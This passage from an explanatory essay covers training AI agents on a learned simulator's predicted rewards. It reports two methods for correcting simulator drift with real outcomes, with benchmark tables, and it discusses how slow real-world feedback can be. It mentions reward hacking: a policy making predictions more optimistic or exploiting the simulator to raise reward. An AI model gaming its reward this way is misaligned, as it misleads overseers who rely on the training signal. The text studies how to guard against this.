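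Yang and colleagues trained agents at two model sizes, using a frozen copy of each agent's starting model as its simulator. On two benchmarks, 4-billion-parameter agents trained only on the simulator's predictions finished 2.3 and 2.6 points behind those trained on real scores. With 9 billion parameters, they finished 2.7 and 3.2 points behind. Using a larger model for both agent and simulator did not reduce the shortfall, although two model sizes and such small differences are weak evidence.

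A frozen copy also stops improving when training begins. If the two roles instead share weights throughout, an update may raise the reward by making the predictions more optimistic. Real data can prevent this. *WMLLM* (2026) describes a single model that proposes candidate solutions, predicts the outcome of each as it does so, and learns from solutions whose real results are known. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) first trains an agent to predict its environment's next state and only later rewards it for completing tasks. Even the prediction stage was open to reward hacking, and simple right-or-wrong rewards were more robust.

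### Rescaling predictions against real results

A developer can also correct the simulator with real outcomes while the policy trains. Yang and colleagues' method, World Model RL (WMRL), leaves the simulator frozen and adjusts its scores:

1. For each competition, the agent writes a group of programs.
2. The simulator reads every program and predicts its score.
3. In about 10% of the groups, called anchor groups, the system also runs the programs and records their real scores.
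4. The system fits a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones, using the programs that have both. The curve may rise or stay flat but never fall. The system refits it at every training step and replaces the remaining predictions with the curve's values.
5. Both kinds of group update the agent, but each anchor group counts more, with weight

ρ = 1 + (current error of the rescaled scores) / (their error at the end of a warm-up phase)

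The errors are mean squared differences from the real scores. Suppose there are 10 anchor groups and 90 others. At the end of the warm-up, ρ is 2, so the anchor groups have 20/110, or about 18%, of the total weight. If the error later grows ninefold, ρ rises to 10 and their share rises to about 53%. Training therefore relies more on reality as the simulator gets worse, even if no one notices.

The table shows average leaderboard percentiles on competitions that the agents hadn't trained on.

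| Agent and training | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B, none | – | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| 4B, real scores | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| 4B, predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| 4B, WMRL | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| 9B, none | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| 9B, real scores | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| 9B, predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 9B, WMRL | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Correction added only about 6% to the resources needed to train on predictions, and the resulting agents outperformed those trained entirely on real scores. This lead is surprising because Yang and colleagues' theorem shows only that WMRL approaches the same optimum as training on real scores. Some of the lead may be chance or a side effect of smoother rewards.

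The real scores help much less without the corrections. When Yang and colleagues mixed the same real and predicted scores without adjusting either, the agents did worse on both benchmarks than with real scores alone. Rescaling alone added 2.2 to 2.8 points over this unadjusted mix, and reweighting alone added 0.9 to 1.7.

A fitted curve that never falls can't reverse the simulator's ranking. In the three-product shop, the simulator scores Z at 0.7 and X at 0.5, although X is better. If Z is as rare in the anchor groups as in the untrained chatbot's recommendations, the curve gives both products about 0.60 and Y 0.40. Training then no longer favours Z over X, so Z stays rare. But the chatbot can learn that Z is worse than X only from the anchor groups.

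Yang and colleagues say the method needs outcomes that can be predicted from what the agent produces, and a small number of real outcomes. A program largely determines its own score, but the result of advice to leave a job depends on many things that aren't in the advice. For such advice, the rescaled scores would have large errors, and training would depend mostly on the few real outcomes.

### Adding real outcomes to the simulator's context

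Lin and colleagues' method, LM2LM, adds real results to the simulator's prompt instead of adjusting its scores. Training starts with the 100 real records and pauses after steps 16, 40 and 64. At each pause, the system does real runs of the current policy's proposals with the highest predicted gains and adds the results to the prompt. By step 96, training has used 200 real runs, including the original 100.

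This kept ranking accuracy between 61% and 69%, while the frozen version's accuracy dropped to 37%. The gap between predicted and real reward fell from 0.85 at step 96 to 0.17 at step 128, after a fourth round of real runs. When Lin and colleagues had the simulator rank the same step-96 proposals, it was right 46% of the time with the old records and 61% with the updated ones, so the improvement came from the new records.

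The choice of proposals to run mattered a great deal. The table compares how policies at step 96 performed on tasks they hadn't trained on, for one of the study's two main types of language model. Gains, in thousandths of a bit per byte, measure how much better the resulting models predict text.

| Policy | Average real gain |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, making the proposals itself | 6.5 |
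| Trained, 100 extra runs chosen at random from the policy's current proposals | 10.8 |
| Trained, 100 extra runs of other proposals, all before training | 14.8 |
| Trained, 100 extra runs of the current proposals with the highest predictions | 17.1 |

Running a random sample of current proposals did worse than starting with more records, so the benefit of new data seems to come from checking the proposals that training is about to reinforce. This supports the earlier suggestion to check a shop's top-ranked recommendations against real purchases.

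The trained policy also made much better proposals than GPT-6 Sol, the model grading it. A simulator can therefore keep giving useful feedback to a policy that has become better than it at the task, at least if the simulator is given enough real results.

Correction worked less well on the NanoChat models. The first round of real runs stopped training from reinforcing the harmful optimiser change, which fell to 8% of the policy's NanoChat proposals. But on new NanoChat tasks, the trained policy's proposals still made the models slightly worse on average. GPT-6 Sol did better on all 17 test cases when it had 300 real records to read.

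The tests of both corrected methods were also fairly easy. Lin and colleagues' policy could combine changes and adjust their settings, but mostly within the same fixed library used for the original records. Neither study followed a series of increasingly capable models, so the results show only that correction can keep up with a single policy during training.

### When outcomes take a year

Real outcomes in these experiments take hours or days. Lin and colleagues' 200 runs, together with the simulator's predictions, took about 343 hours, or two weeks. Many kinds of advice take far longer to prove good or bad, and the policy may change a lot in the meantime.

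Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, doubles roughly every four months. Suppose a chatbot advises people on whether to leave their jobs, and it takes a year to see how things turned out. Task length would double three times in that year, so the newest outcomes would come from advice given by a policy that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's policy can.

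| Time until the outcome is known | Doublings in that time | Task length now, relative to when the advice was given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 weeks | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 year | 3 | 8 times |
| 2 years | 6 | 64 times |

The length of task a policy can handle doesn't measure how hard the policy is to simulate. A policy that can work eight times as long may still recommend the same televisions, and a policy could learn a new way to exploit the simulator without handling longer tasks. In the worst case, a task eight times as long has eight times as many steps to simulate. In the earlier example, where the safe horizon was 11 steps, the simulator would then have to be about 75 times as accurate to give the same guarantee.

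Old outcomes keep some of their value, however. If set A tends to fail in its second year, it will do so whichever chatbot recommended it. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, records that didn't come from the current policy produced about 91% of the improvement that targeted checks did (from −7.9 to 14.8, compared with 17.1). Old data is least useful for judging advice that earlier policies never gave and for predicting how people will react to a new policy.

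A developer could shorten the delay by using early signs, such as whether customers return a television within a month. These work well for a fault that is obvious on delivery, like the wrong resolution. But if the set will fail in its second year, a customer who keeps it after a month is only predicting that it will last.
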